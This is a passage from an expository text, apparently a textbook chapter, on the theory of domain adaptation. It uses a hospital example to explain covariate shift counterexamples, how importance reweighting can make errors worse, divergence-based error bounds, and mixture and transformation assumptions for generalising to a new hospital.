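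Covariate shift and similar records do not together guarantee a low error at the new hospital. In one example, the hypothesis class consists of cut-offs on one laboratory value, with patients below the cut-off counted as ill. The source hospital's analyser reports only values with an odd last digit, and the new hospital's reports only values with an even one. Everyone at the source hospital is healthy and everyone at the new hospital is ill. Covariate shift holds because no value occurs at both hospitals. The values alternate so finely that every interval contains nearly the same share of patients at each, so $\Delta$ is close to zero. Each hospital has a perfect cut-off of its own, but a model trained at the source hospital calls nearly everyone healthy and is wrong about nearly everyone at the new one. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the general theorem for this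 pair of assumptions gives an error above $1/2$ with high probability.

No real analyser works like the one in Ben-David and colleagues' example, but the problem it illustrates is realistic. The covariate shift assumption restricts the labels only for records that occur at both hospitals. With twenty laboratory values per patient, two samples will almost never share an identical record, so almost any pattern of labels is compatible with the assumption.

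Assuming covariate shift and a shared good model is not enough for a guarantee, because we can't tell from an adult hospital's data which of two rules is right about children, even if we add unlabelled records from a children's hospital.

Stronger assumptions help, but learning may still require a very large number of patients. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), Ben-David and Urner add the assumption that some model in a small class makes no mistakes at the new hospital. Even with this and very strong assumptions about how the two hospitals are related, the total number of patients needed grows without limit as the number of possible records grows. In some settings, though, most of these patients can be unlabelled ones from the new hospital, and no more labelled source patients are needed than in ordinary learning, so unlabelled records can provably replace labelled ones. In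 2025, Dwork and colleagues raised the open question of whether a model that adapts to unlabelled local records could be trained on fewer hospitals than the domain shattering dimension requires.

### When reweighting makes things worse

A common way to use unlabelled records is to give more weight to source patients who resemble those at the new hospital. Suppose 80% of the source hospital's patients are young and 20% are elderly. Model $f$ is right about all the young patients and wrong about all the elderly ones, and model $g$ does the reverse. Without weights, a team would choose $f$. If 90% of the new hospital's patients are elderly, the reweighted error estimates are 90% for $f$ and 10% for $g$, so the team switches to $g$.

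If elderly patients get the same labels at the new hospital as at the source, reweighting is a great improvement. If they get the opposite labels, $f$ makes no mistakes at the new hospital and $g$ is wrong about everybody. The team has the same data in both cases. Ben-David and colleagues prove that there are such pairs of tasks, where reweighting helps a great deal in one and does great damage in the other.

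Reweighting therefore needs covariate shift and a source that contains every kind of patient the new hospital treats, the same two assumptions that rule out the two-world argument. If both hold, the argument from the start of this section also applies to patients. When no kind of patient is more than five times as common at the new hospital as in the training data, a training error of 2% means an error of at most 10% at the new hospital.

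### Bounding the difference directly

Other guarantees assume a limit on how the new hospital can differ from the training hospitals.

| Assumption | Promise for the new hospital | What unlabelled records can reveal | What they cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar records and a shared good model | Error at most the source error plus $\Delta + \lambda$ | $\Delta$ | $\lambda$ |
| A mixture of training hospitals | Error at most the worst training hospital's | Groups of patients outside the range seen in training | New labelling habits |
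| A known transformation of a training hospital | Error at most the worst over all transformed training data | Records that no listed transformation produces | New labelling habits |

The divergence bound in the first row belongs to the line of work in Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $h^\star$ be the shared good model, $S$ the source hospital and $T$ the new one. If $h$ is wrong about a patient at $T$, either $h^\star$ is wrong too or the two models disagree. They disagree at most $\Delta$ more often at $T$ than at $S$, and whenever they disagree at $S$, one of them is wrong there. Hence

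$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \le \mathrm{err}_T(h^\star) + \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \mathrm{err}_S(h^\star) + \Delta = \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \Delta + \lambda.$$

Suppose the mark agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of patients at the source hospital, so its error there is 0.10. The disagreement rates of 26% and 74% from above give $\Delta = 0.48$. The sign is the shared good model, and its errors at the two hospitals give $\lambda = 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40$. The bound is therefore $0.10 + 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.98$, close to the true error of 0.90. A team could measure the large $\Delta$ from unlabelled records and treat it as a warning. If the new hospital instead has the same mix of patients but reverses every code, $\Delta$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1, and the team could not detect the change from unlabelled records.

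Matching representations, a method from the section on invariance, reduces $\Delta$ but does not solve this problem. The network may match the healthy patients at one hospital with the ill patients at the other. The features then look alike and the source error is low, but the model is wrong about every patient at the new hospital. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple counterexample showing that matched features and low source error do not guarantee low target error.

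With some labelled local patients, a team can minimise a weighted sum of source error and local error. Ben-David and his co-authors derive the best weights from the divergence, the two sample sizes and the complexity of the class. Their bound is never worse than the bound for local patients alone. This is compatible with the lower bound in *Rural Readiness*, because source patients help only to the extent that the two hospitals are similar, and an adversary can make them very different.

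A simpler assumption is that the new hospital's distribution is a mixture of the training hospitals' distributions, $D' = \sum_i w_i D_i$, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Mohri and co-authors used it in 2019 for a learner with data from several sources. The new hospital's error is then the same weighted average of the training hospitals' errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Min-max training minimises that largest error, which limits the error on every mixture without requiring the weights to be known. The training hospitals don't have to be random draws, but the new hospital must lie within their range in every respect. If between 10% and 30% of patients at each training hospital are over 80, a hospital with 50% is not a mixture. Neither is one with a new scanner, or one that codes borderline kidney injury more strictly than any training hospital. The outside hospital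 isn't a mixture either, because the mark is 10% reliable there and 85% to 95% reliable at the training hospitals.

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, allow the new hospital to lie some distance from the nearest mixture. For any weights $w_i$, they bound its risk by

$$\sum_i w_i R_{D_i}(h) + L\, W_1\Big(D', \sum_i w_i D_i\Big),$$

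where $W_1$ is the average distance one must move patients, in the model's feature space, to turn the mixture into the new hospital, and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the features. A reversal of labels changes the risk without moving any features, so the distance has to take the labels into account, and unlabelled records cannot supply it. To get something they can train on, Yeom and colleagues replace a related distance with a training loss, a measure of scatter, and the diameter of the feature space. No such distance can exceed the diameter anyway, so this last bound holds even if training achieves nothing. Their method may still work well, but the bound doesn't explain why.

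Transformations are a good way to model differences in equipment. Shao and co-authors in 2022, and Montasser and co-authors in 2024, assumed that a known set of transformations generates the new data from the training data. A team can then apply every transformation to its labelled training records and choose the model whose worst error across the transformations is lowest. Suppose analysers elsewhere read up to 10% higher than those at the training hospitals, and the rule is "sepsis if lactate is above 4". The rule's answer can change only for patients whose lactate would read between about 3.6 and 4 at a training hospital. If these make up 3% of patients, the error rises by at most three percentage points.

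A laboratory can check this assumption without any diagnoses by running the same blood samples on both machines, so it is the easiest of these assumptions to verify. But it covers only the measurements. If the new hospital also treats sepsis an hour earlier or defines it differently, correcting the lactate values will not account for the change.
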